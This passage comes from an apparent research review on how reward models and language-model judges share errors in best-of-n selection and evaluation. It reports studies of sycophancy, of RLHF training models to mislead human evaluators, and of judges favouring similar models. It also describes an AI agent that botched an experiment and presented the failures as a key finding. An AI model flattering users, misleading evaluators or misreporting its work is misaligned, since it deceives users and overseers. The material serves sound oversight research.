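The one-word studies also suggest that the two families share some errors. Christian and colleagues compared their ten reward models with rankings from a website where users choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The reward models agreed with one another at 0.55 on average, but with the human ranking at only 0.29. After adjusting for their agreement with the human ranking,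 the correlation between two typical reward models is still about 0.51. Not all of this is error, since the website's users aren't a representative sample and they answered a somewhat different question, but some of it looks like shared error. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 items in the human ranking, but 6,591st on average in the reward models' rankings. The researchers suspect that identity groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected answers in preference data. If so, a new base model trained on similar preferences would probably learn the same association.

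## Biases that come from shared preference data and annotators

Changing the base model doesn't remove bias that comes from the preference data. Some of this bias is specific to a dataset and depends on which language models wrote the answers, what instructions the annotators followed and how the developers turned ratings into labels. Annotators may also prefer confident or agreeable answers whatever dataset they are working on. Collecting a new dataset can remove the bias specific to the old one, but the annotators' bias will remain if the new annotators have the same preferences. Randomly splitting one dataset removes neither kind of bias.

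### What a random split leaves in both halves

Suppose that annotators who see two equally good answers choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. If the dataset has 2,000 such pairs and is split randomly between two models, each model trains on about 1,000. Chance differences between the halves make each model's bonus vary around 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.06, so one might learn 0.36 and the other 0.45. The 0.41 points are shared error, and only the deviations from it, which are unrelated, are private to each model.

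Quadrupling the data would halve the deviations and leave the bonus at 0.41. The two models would agree more closely, but the evaluator would still overrate agreeable winners.

The selector's and evaluator's errors are unrelated only if the data split keeps related labels together. When an annotator ranks nine answers to a prompt, misjudging one of them affects 8 of the 36 resulting pairs. Splitting by pair would put some of those 8 in each half, while splitting by prompt keeps them all in one. Splitting by annotator also keeps each person's habits in one half, but habits that most annotators share still appear in both.

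*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the bias doesn't depend on sampling noise. With unlimited comparisons and annotators whose choices fit the formula, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the annotators' log odds of choosing agreement are positive on average. A majority for agreement isn't enough. If annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 2% of the time in a tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log odds are slightly negative.

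### Preference data reused across open reward models

Reward models from different developers often learn from the same data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a collection of 80,000 preference pairs that contained prompts overlapping with a benchmark, and reports the same problem in two other popular datasets, Preference 700K and Nectar. Developers had used these datasets to train many of the open reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard, including several near the top. The Llama and Gemma experiment used the cleaned version of the Skywork collection, which has about 77,000 pairs.

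SynPref-40M, a later Skywork collection, pools publicly available preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports removing exact duplicates within and across the source datasets. This prevents double counting within the collection, but a reward model trained on it may still share pairs with any model trained on one of the sources.

Preference datasets with different names can overlap. UltraFeedback and UltraFeedback-Binarized, for example, are two versions of the same material, so an evaluator trained on one is hardly held out from a selector trained on the other. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) treats them as one family when it checks its results. Together they supplied 22,142 of the 24,806 pairs in its final test set. Removing overlapping prompts eliminated 2,245 pairs.

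Even when two reward models are known to have training datasets in common, a researcher would have to trace both models' data to the original sources and compare the prompts to find out what fraction of their training pairs they share.

Using a different dataset can matter because datasets differ in content and in how people or models labeled them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares 41,787 examples from three sources. Anthropic's data consist mostly of factual questions, while the Community Alignment dataset has relatively more about morals, relationships and how users see themselves. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer's averaged scores often conflict with a separate reward model's scores. This suggests that part of what a reward model learns is specific to one labeling method, though it doesn't show which scores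 are right.

Even separate datasets may contain answers generated by the same language models. Fein and colleagues point out that models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families generated many of the answers in several popular datasets, so reward models could learn to favor those families' styles.

The way a dataset is collected can also strengthen annotators' biases. In Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief may then prefer the answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separate annotators would produce less biased reward models, but they don't test this.

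### Sycophancy under best-of-n

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then predicted the annotators' choices from those features. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

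Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer was chosen, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a bonus of at most 0.24 points between otherwise equal answers. This bias is modest, but splitting the preference data at random would leave it in both halves.

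#### Claude 2's preference model, 2023

The researchers then ran best-of-n with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each prompt, they drew 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected the highest-scoring one at n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For comparison, they used the same preference model with a short exchange added before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees.

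The ordinary preference model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the prompted one. But as n grew, the answers it selected became less sycophantic on two of the three measures, which tested whether answers shifted toward a user's stated belief and whether they repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. A selector with a sycophantic bias can therefore still reduce sycophancy, because it also rewards truthfulness, but the bias makes the reduction smaller than the same set of answers allowed.

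The two selectors had identical weights and training data, so the ordinary selector must have been able to detect some of the differences that the prompt made the other one favor. An evaluator trained on the other half of the data would probably have shared the ordinary selector's leaning.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The researchers instructed the language model to agree convincingly with the user, drew 4,096 answers per misconception and had different selectors choose among them. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that always preferred truthful answers would have done so only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the sample contained a truthful answer but the preference model chose a sycophantic one. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because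 the language model was instructed to agree with the user.

#### Prompts that favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the mixed results. They took many questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Under best-of-n, sycophancy rose with n on these prompts and fell on the others, so the average over all prompts can rise or fall depending on the mix.

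They also give an exact formula, a version of the earlier one based on an answer's rank by selector score. If U is that rank, and A is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other, then

change in the rate of agreement = n · Cov(A, U^(n−1)).

Suppose 20% of answers agree, and those answers have an average rank of 0.6. With n = 2, the covariance is 0.02 and the rate of agreement rises by 4 percentage points, to 24%.

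Reward models with different architectures favored agreement on a similar share of prompts. This suggests a common cause, but two models could each favor agreement on 35% of prompts and overlap on only some of them. An evaluator shares this error with the selector only on the prompts where both favor agreement. When annotators' choices cause the selector to favor agreement, an evaluator trained on similar choices will probably overrate the outputs it selects.

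#### Later reward models and language models

Newer reward models still tend to agree with users who are wrong, as the Skywork and Allen Institute results showed. Fein and colleagues also tested an older model built on Microsoft's DeBERTa, which agreed with a user's wrong answer 63% of the time. They tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from each model's internal representation, but couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This error is therefore hard to remove from an evaluator's score.

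Changing the base model may not help with one form of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open language models at successive stages of training. The behavior was largely absent from the base models but present in every version with further training. That training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference data, so the result doesn't show that annotators are the cause. The study also tested language models, and reward models may differ.

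### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Sycophantic answers often differ from truthful ones in other ways, such as tone or length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites so that any accidental marks of rewriting would be in both. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair.

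Four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, were all trained on the Skywork data. Their rankings differed from the majority human vote on an average of 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which both the models and the voters usually preferred.

For sycophancy, reward models and people chose the flattering version about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs. They would have disagreed on 50% if both had chosen at random. Language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

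#### How much the training data explain

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn both preferences from the labels.

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in preference data, but some of the apparent exaggeration would arise even in a model that learned the annotators' preferences perfectly. If annotators prefer jargon 54.4% of the time, such a model would add 0.18 points to the reward of an answer with jargon. When two answers differ only in jargon, it would always score the one with jargon higher, while a majority of three annotators would prefer that answer only 57% of the time. The model and the majority would therefore disagree on 43% of these pairs.

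The correlations are better evidence of a real difference between people and the reward models. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models on the same pairs. If the models had only exaggerated a slight human preference, the two correlations would have the same sign. Vagueness correlated about as strongly with people's choices in the training data as with their votes on the new pairs, so the imbalance in the labels doesn't explain why the models favor vagueness so much more than people do. The models may be rewarding something that often accompanies it.

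The researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. This cut the models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already chose flattery slightly less often than people did and the new data made them choose it even less.

Corrections for length bias can overshoot. Fein and colleagues found that the older DeBERTa model favored wordy answers, while several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against length bias, penalized them. Pairing an old selector with a new evaluator could therefore overcorrect for length, while pairing two old models would leave the bias in place.

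A Llama-based evaluator may be a poor check on a Gemma-based selector if both were trained on Skywork's data. The same weakness affects Google's T5 reward models, which all learned to favor lists, and translation metrics trained on the same human ratings. But how often a model prefers a feature doesn't show how much that preference inflates scores in best-of-n. A bonus of 0.18 points changes which answer is selected only when the best answers score almost the same.

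### When people approve wrong answers

People who judge the winning outputs can catch errors that two reward models share, but only if they don't make the same errors themselves. In the misconception experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked five crowdworkers per pair to choose between a sycophantic answer and a truthful one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually chose the truthful answer, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions.

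In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the problem under reinforcement learning. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The story task used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

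| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason to look for mistakes.

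In the programming task, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose it because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. People's judgments correlated at 0.59 with this reward but only 0.49 with actual correctness. Best-of-n with the same reward would also select some programs that pass these tests but fail on unusual inputs, and people who write only simple tests would approve many of them.

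#### The 2026 critique

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward models for the story task never received the story, so they could reward only how persuasive an answer sounded. The language model received such a short excerpt that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable from it. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by learning to sound correct.

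Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they reintroduced the missing information problem but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This makes it doubtful that ordinary training misleads people as much as the original figures suggest. But the critique covers only one of the three settings and doesn't include a repeat of the human judgments. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and the critique doesn't include a retest with this milder problem corrected. The original evaluators approved many wrong answers, so the original study still shows that hurried people can be a poor check on persuasive text. It is much weaker evidence about how often a normal reward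 model would select such text.

Agreement among annotators doesn't rule out a shared bias, because agreement statistics would reveal random disagreement but not a mistake they all make. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major papers on training with human feedback don't report these statistics in their methods.

### If preference is the target

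One could argue that an annotator's taste isn't an error. If the goal is to produce answers people like, and people like lists, then a selector that rewards lists is working as intended, and an evaluator that agrees with it is correct.

Whether annotators' tastes count as errors depends on why their choices matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may stand in for the developers, in which case a taste the developers don't share is an error. They may provide evidence about something else, such as whether an answer is true, in which case a preference for confident falsehoods is an error. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave, in which case their tastes help define the target.

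The earlier normal example shows how much this choice matters. With 16 answers, the gain was 2.50 on the selector's scores and 1.87 on the evaluator's. If the shared component C consists entirely of annotators' taste for agreement, changing the target changes the true gain but not these scores.

| Target | True gain | Evaluator's overstatement | Share of the selector's inflation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
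| Annotators' choices, with their taste counted in full | 1.87 | 0 | 0% |
| Their taste counts half | 1.56 | 0.31 | 33% |
| Quality apart from their taste | 1.25 | 0.62 | 50% |
| Agreement counts against an answer, at half weight | 0.94 | 0.94 | 60% |

These are the two indistinguishable worlds from earlier, with two more targets. More data can't show which row applies until someone decides what the scores should measure.

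The reply has limits even when preference is the target. Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers have agreed to be bound by their choices. A few people supplied much of WebGPT's data and most of Anthropic's early data. Where their tastes differ from the wider public's, two reward models trained on their choices share an error about what people prefer. The reply also doesn't justify the Skywork-trained models' bias toward vague answers, because people who were asked about the same answers didn't share that bias.

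It is less clear how to count agreement with users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive it. Some users may welcome a supportive tone and still object to a false answer. Coyne recommends separating such dimensions and choosing the annotators' role for each. A held-out reward model could judge tone fairly while sharing a large error about facts with the selector, and a single overall score would mix the two.

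## Judges from other model families and the 2026 covariance audit

A researcher who suspects that two reward models share their annotators' biases can choose an evaluator that was not trained on the selector's preference data. A common choice now is a prompted language model from another developer, which needs no further training and differs from the selector in its base model, training data and annotators. But developers train their models on much of the same web text and in similar ways, so models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

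### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counts how often the two chose the same answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guesses |
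|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed only modestly more often than models from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy, the difference was about 2 percentage points on Helm. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

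More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation raised agreement by about 5 points. An accurate evaluator can still be a good choice, because the share of the selector's inflation that survives in its score also depends on how large its errors are. Suppose an evaluator's errors are as large as the selector's and have a residual correlation of 0.5 with them. Its score would contain 50% of the selector's inflation. If a more accurate evaluator had a correlation of 0.6 but errors half as large, its score would contain 30%.

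Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models agree on an answer that counts as wrong. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. Noise in the human ratings also inflates this correlation, as the discussion of anchors below explains.

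*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Judges that favor similar models

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades will mark some wrong answers as right. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model it grades answers 60 correctly, including 55 of the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those, as random guesses would, the judge accepts 55 + 5 = 60 answers, which happens to match the number the model got right. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge accepts 64.

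Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's provider, and understated that of stronger models, which were sometimes right where the judge was wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested written answers. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar each model was to the judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

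similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two unrelated models that each get half of a set of ten-option questions right would agree on about 28% of them. Two models with that accuracy that agree on 50% have a similarity of 0.31.

Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is deserved, since accurate models resemble a good judge partly by being right. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions, at 51% to 41%. The control is imperfect, because a model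 may do better or worse when it has to write out its answer. Still, leaving the judge's own model out of a comparison doesn't make the judge neutral.

#### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own output. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models can recognize and favor their own output even when people consider the alternatives equally good. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more advanced ones were no less biased toward themselves, and sometimes more.

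A model might favor its own output partly because it overlooks the same flaws when grading as when working. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge that overlooked the same mistake would probably accept the finding.

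A fixed bonus for one model's output doesn't change which of that model's answers wins best-of-n, but it does affect comparisons between the winners and answers from another system or from humans. A blind spot that the judge and selector share is harder to avoid, because it can raise the scores of only some of the n answers.

A judge can also be related to the selector through training data. Tech Times mentions preference leakage, a judge's bias toward models trained on data from the judge itself or a closely related model. A selector trained on UltraFeedback, for example, learned from GPT-4's ratings, so an OpenAI judge might share some of the selector's preferences even if the selector's developer has no connection with OpenAI. Benchmarks can have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided RewardBench 2 partly because GPT-4o and Claude had supplied some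 of its correct labels and both model families were among the judges being tested.

### The effective size of a panel

Some researchers use a panel of judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

With unrelated errors this would be σ²/J. The effective panel size is the number of unrelated judges whose average would be equally accurate:

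effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Four judges with ρ = 0.5 have an effective size of 4/2.5 = 1.6. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ = 2.

Kohli applied the formula to nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 items, the judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

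New prompt wordings and a higher temperature barely changed these results, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli's test on RewardBench is closer to best-of-n, because the judges choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. On this test, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective size was 2.0.

We can't put these correlations directly into the formula for the surviving share. When two answers are almost equally good, even judges with unrelated errors will often both choose the wrong one, and their verdicts will correlate. On the sentence task, difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally, the average correlation fell to 0.06. But some items may be hard for language models even when people agree on them, and the shuffle doesn't account for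 that kind of difficulty.

Using judges from different families helped Kohli's panel surprisingly little. Errors correlated only 0.05 more within families than across them on the sentence task, and 0.11 more on RewardBench. The three most correlated pairs on the sentence task were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge set-ups to check labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of those set-ups apparently differed only in their prompts, which would raise the figure within families. The correlation across families was similar in Kohli's panel, at 0.39.

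A panel sometimes beats its best member, as SynthAVE's did. Kohli's panel beat its best judge by 0.2 percentage points on one sentence task but lost on the other three tests. On RewardBench, one of those three, the panel was right on 92.7% of items and the best judge on 95.5%. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Picking the best judge requires correct labels, so a researcher without them may still be better off with the panel.

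If a panel only evaluates best-of-n and averages its judges' scores, the gain it measures is exactly the average of the gains the judges would measure separately. If each of nine judges overstates the gain by 0.6 points, so does the panel. A panel is more useful as the selector, where private error affects which answer wins.

### Why a panel can't detect an error that all its judges share

Comparing the judges' scores with one another doesn't reveal shared error. Afrin and Shihab's proof takes only a few lines. Write judge j's score for an answer as q + eⱼ, where q is target quality and eⱼ is the judge's error, both relative to the average answer to the prompt. Now take any quantity h that differs between answers and averages zero, such as a bonus for answers with lists. Imagine a second world in which quality is q + h and judge j's error is eⱼ − h. The scores there are

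(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ.

Suppose that in one world all the judges overrate answers with lists by h, and in another those answers really are better by h. Each judge gives each answer the same score in both worlds, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two worlds, however many judges there are and however different their base models. The earlier pair of worlds with identical scores is a special case.

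The amount of disagreement between judges can be misleading, because judges with more strongly correlated errors agree more closely, but averaging their scores reduces error less. For four judges with equal error variance σ², σ² is the sum of the variance of the panel's average error and the expected disagreement around that average. These are 62.5% and 37.5% of σ² when the error correlation ρ is 0.5, and 92.5% and 7.5% when ρ is 0.9.

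Getting past this limit requires either information from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors arise. A method called CARE makes such an assumption by modeling hidden factors that influence several judges, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the accuracy of that model.

### A held-out judge as the truth

Researchers often get their outside information from a held-out judge, whose scores they treat as the truth. Afrin and Shihab call such a stand-in an anchor. Suppose the anchor's score is q + η, where η is its own error and is unrelated to the panel's errors. Subtracting it from judge j's score leaves eⱼ − η, and the same η appears in every judge's apparent error. For two judges j and k,

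Cov(eⱼ − η, eₖ − η) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) + Var(η).

When the anchor underrates an answer, the whole panel appears to overrate it, so the anchor's independent noise looks exactly like an error that every judge shares.

For example, suppose four judges have unrelated errors with a variance of 1, and the anchor's noise has a variance of 0.5. The judges' apparent errors then have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5, for a correlation of one third. The panel's effective size appears to be 2, though it is really 4. The résumé study has the same weakness, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating.

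A noisy anchor can make a panel look worse than it is, but an anchor that shares the panel's error can make it look better. For example, if the held-out judge used as the anchor overrates lists by the same amount as all the panel's judges, the overrating cancels in the subtraction and the audit does not detect it.

#### Two anchors

Afrin and Shihab correct for independent noise by using two anchors, with errors η₁ and η₂. They calculate one judge's apparent error from the first anchor and the other judge's from the second. Expanding the covariance gives

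Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) − Cov(eⱼ, η₂) − Cov(η₁, eₖ) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. There is no Var(η) term because no anchor is multiplied by itself. The same calculation with j = k gives a single judge's error variance.

The correction fails if the anchors don't meet these conditions. Suppose the judges' shared error has a variance of 0.5, which is also the true covariance between any two judges' errors.

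| Anchors' errors | Estimated covariance |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors | 0.5 |
| Both contain another bias, with a variance of 0.3, that the judges lack | 0.8 |
| Both contain the judges' shared error | 0 |
| Only one contains the judges' shared error | 0 |

A bias that only the anchors share makes the panel look worse than it is. A single anchor with the judges' shared error hides that error completely. Adding an excellent second anchor doesn't reveal it, because the error has already canceled from one side of the calculation.

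Two language models from different companies are therefore doubtful anchors, because such models often make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge. But if the checker is exact, it can fill both roles, and the judge adds only the risk that its errors correlate with the panel's.

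In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, a single anchor gave estimates of 0.87, 1.12 and 1.63 when its noise variance was 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The two-anchor estimates stayed at about 0.62. Afrin and Shihab generated the anchors' errors independently, so the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real anchors meet the conditions.

### The audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab then audited five public reward models from three families: three versions of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, one model built on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models, SmolLM2 360M and Qwen2.5 0.5B, wrote up to 32 answers per prompt. The winner was the answer with the highest average score from the panel of five, and a held-out Llama-based reward model served as the anchor. The table gives results for 200 test prompts with 32 answers each. Overstatement is the panel's score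 for the winner minus the anchor's score for it. Shortfall is the anchor's highest score for any of the answers minus its score for the winner.

| Answers from | Panel | Effective size | Overstatement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | One DeBERTa | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | Two DeBERTas, Gemma and Mistral | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 | One DeBERTa | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 | Two DeBERTas, Gemma and Mistral | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

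The larger panel cut the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but the shortfall by only 10% and 16%. This direction is expected if averaging removes private error. However, the panels differ in mix of families as well as size, and the Gemma or Mistral model might be better than the DeBERTa models.

The effective size of about 1.5 is even less certain, because it depends on the Llama-based anchor. For SmolLM2, the reported figures imply an average covariance of about 0.9 between the judges' apparent errors. Independent noise in the anchor with a variance of about 0.9 would produce all of this covariance, even if the judges shared no errors. If the anchor shares errors with the panel, the true effective size could be below 1.5.

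#### Two anchors that disagreed

Afrin and Shihab also compared the Llama-based anchor with a Mistral-based one, using eight answers per prompt from Qwen2.5 1.5B. The anchors' scores correlated at 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The winners' average shortfall on open-ended prompts was 4.0 when measured with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. A difference in scale could explain some of that gap but not the negative correlation, which means that at least one of the anchors must be a very poor measure of quality on those prompts.

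On GSM8K, a checker could identify the correct answers. Among problems with at least one correct answer, the Llama-based anchor ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time, the Mistral-based anchor 66% and a panel of DeBERTa models 62%. The anchors were only somewhat better than the models they were supposed to check. A similar test on programming problems failed because the Qwen model didn't solve any of them.

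#### All 31 panels on problems with known answers

The most informative test used correctness as the target quality. SmolLM2 generated 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible panels of the five reward models. This separates the effect of panel size from the effect of any particular model's quality.

The five-model panel chose a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although a correct one was available for about 37%. Compared with the average single model, the panel chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). With each problem's average removed, it also overstated the quality of its chosen answers by 0.107 less (0.080 to 0.139). This is good evidence that averaging reduces a selector's overstatement in real models. The gain in correct answers was small and could be close to zero.

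Five more elaborate methods of choosing or combining the scores, including CARE, did not select detectably more correct answers than the plain average. But only about 3% of SmolLM2's answers were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish the methods, and the results may not carry over to a more capable language model.

#### An uninformative guarantee

Afrin and Shihab also used the two-anchor method to calculate an upper limit on the winner's error, with the GSM8K checker as one anchor and the Llama-based model as the other. They estimated the panel's error variance from 80 pairs of answers. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of answers, the limit was no lower than the largest error the scale allowed. They calculated that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

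The small variance estimates also depend on the Llama-based model's errors being unrelated to the panel's. If the two share errors, the estimates are too low. Afrin and Shihab could have avoided this assumption by using the checker for both anchors.

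## Checks against known truth: gold reward models, checkable answers and human labels

In Afrin and Shihab's audit, a program that checked math answers settled a question that two reward models used as anchors could not, because the program measured target quality rather than adding another estimate of it. Researchers can measure target quality with a simulation that defines it, questions with checkable answers, or human labels on a sample of the outputs.

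### Gold reward models

Gao and colleagues wanted to study best-of-n far beyond the point where they could afford human labels, so they used a reward model in place of human labelers. This gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model trained by Ouyang and colleagues. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained selectors with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, ran best-of-n with each selector, and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

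Inside the simulation the gold score is target quality by definition. The selector's inflation is therefore exactly its reported gain minus the gain in gold score. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold gain follows

gold gain = d · (α − β · d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The gold reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. This formula was chosen after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The coefficient β, which causes the decline, shrank smoothly as the selectors got larger. Nobody could have collected enough human ratings to establish a curve like this.

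This measurement is exact only if the gold model's score is defined as true quality. Suppose that score is V + C, where V is target quality as people would judge it and C is the gold model's own error. A selector trained on the gold model's labels learns both V and C, and adds a private error U. In the running normal example with n = 16, the gain is 2.50 on the selector's score and 1.87 on the gold score, so the experiment shows inflation of 0.63. The gain in V is 1.25, so the real inflation is twice as large. The experiment misses half of it because the simulation counts C as quality.

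Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that the results might not transfer to real labels because reward models correlate substantially with one another. All their reward models used the GPT-3 design, so the gold model's preferences may have been easier for a selector to learn than people's preferences would have been.

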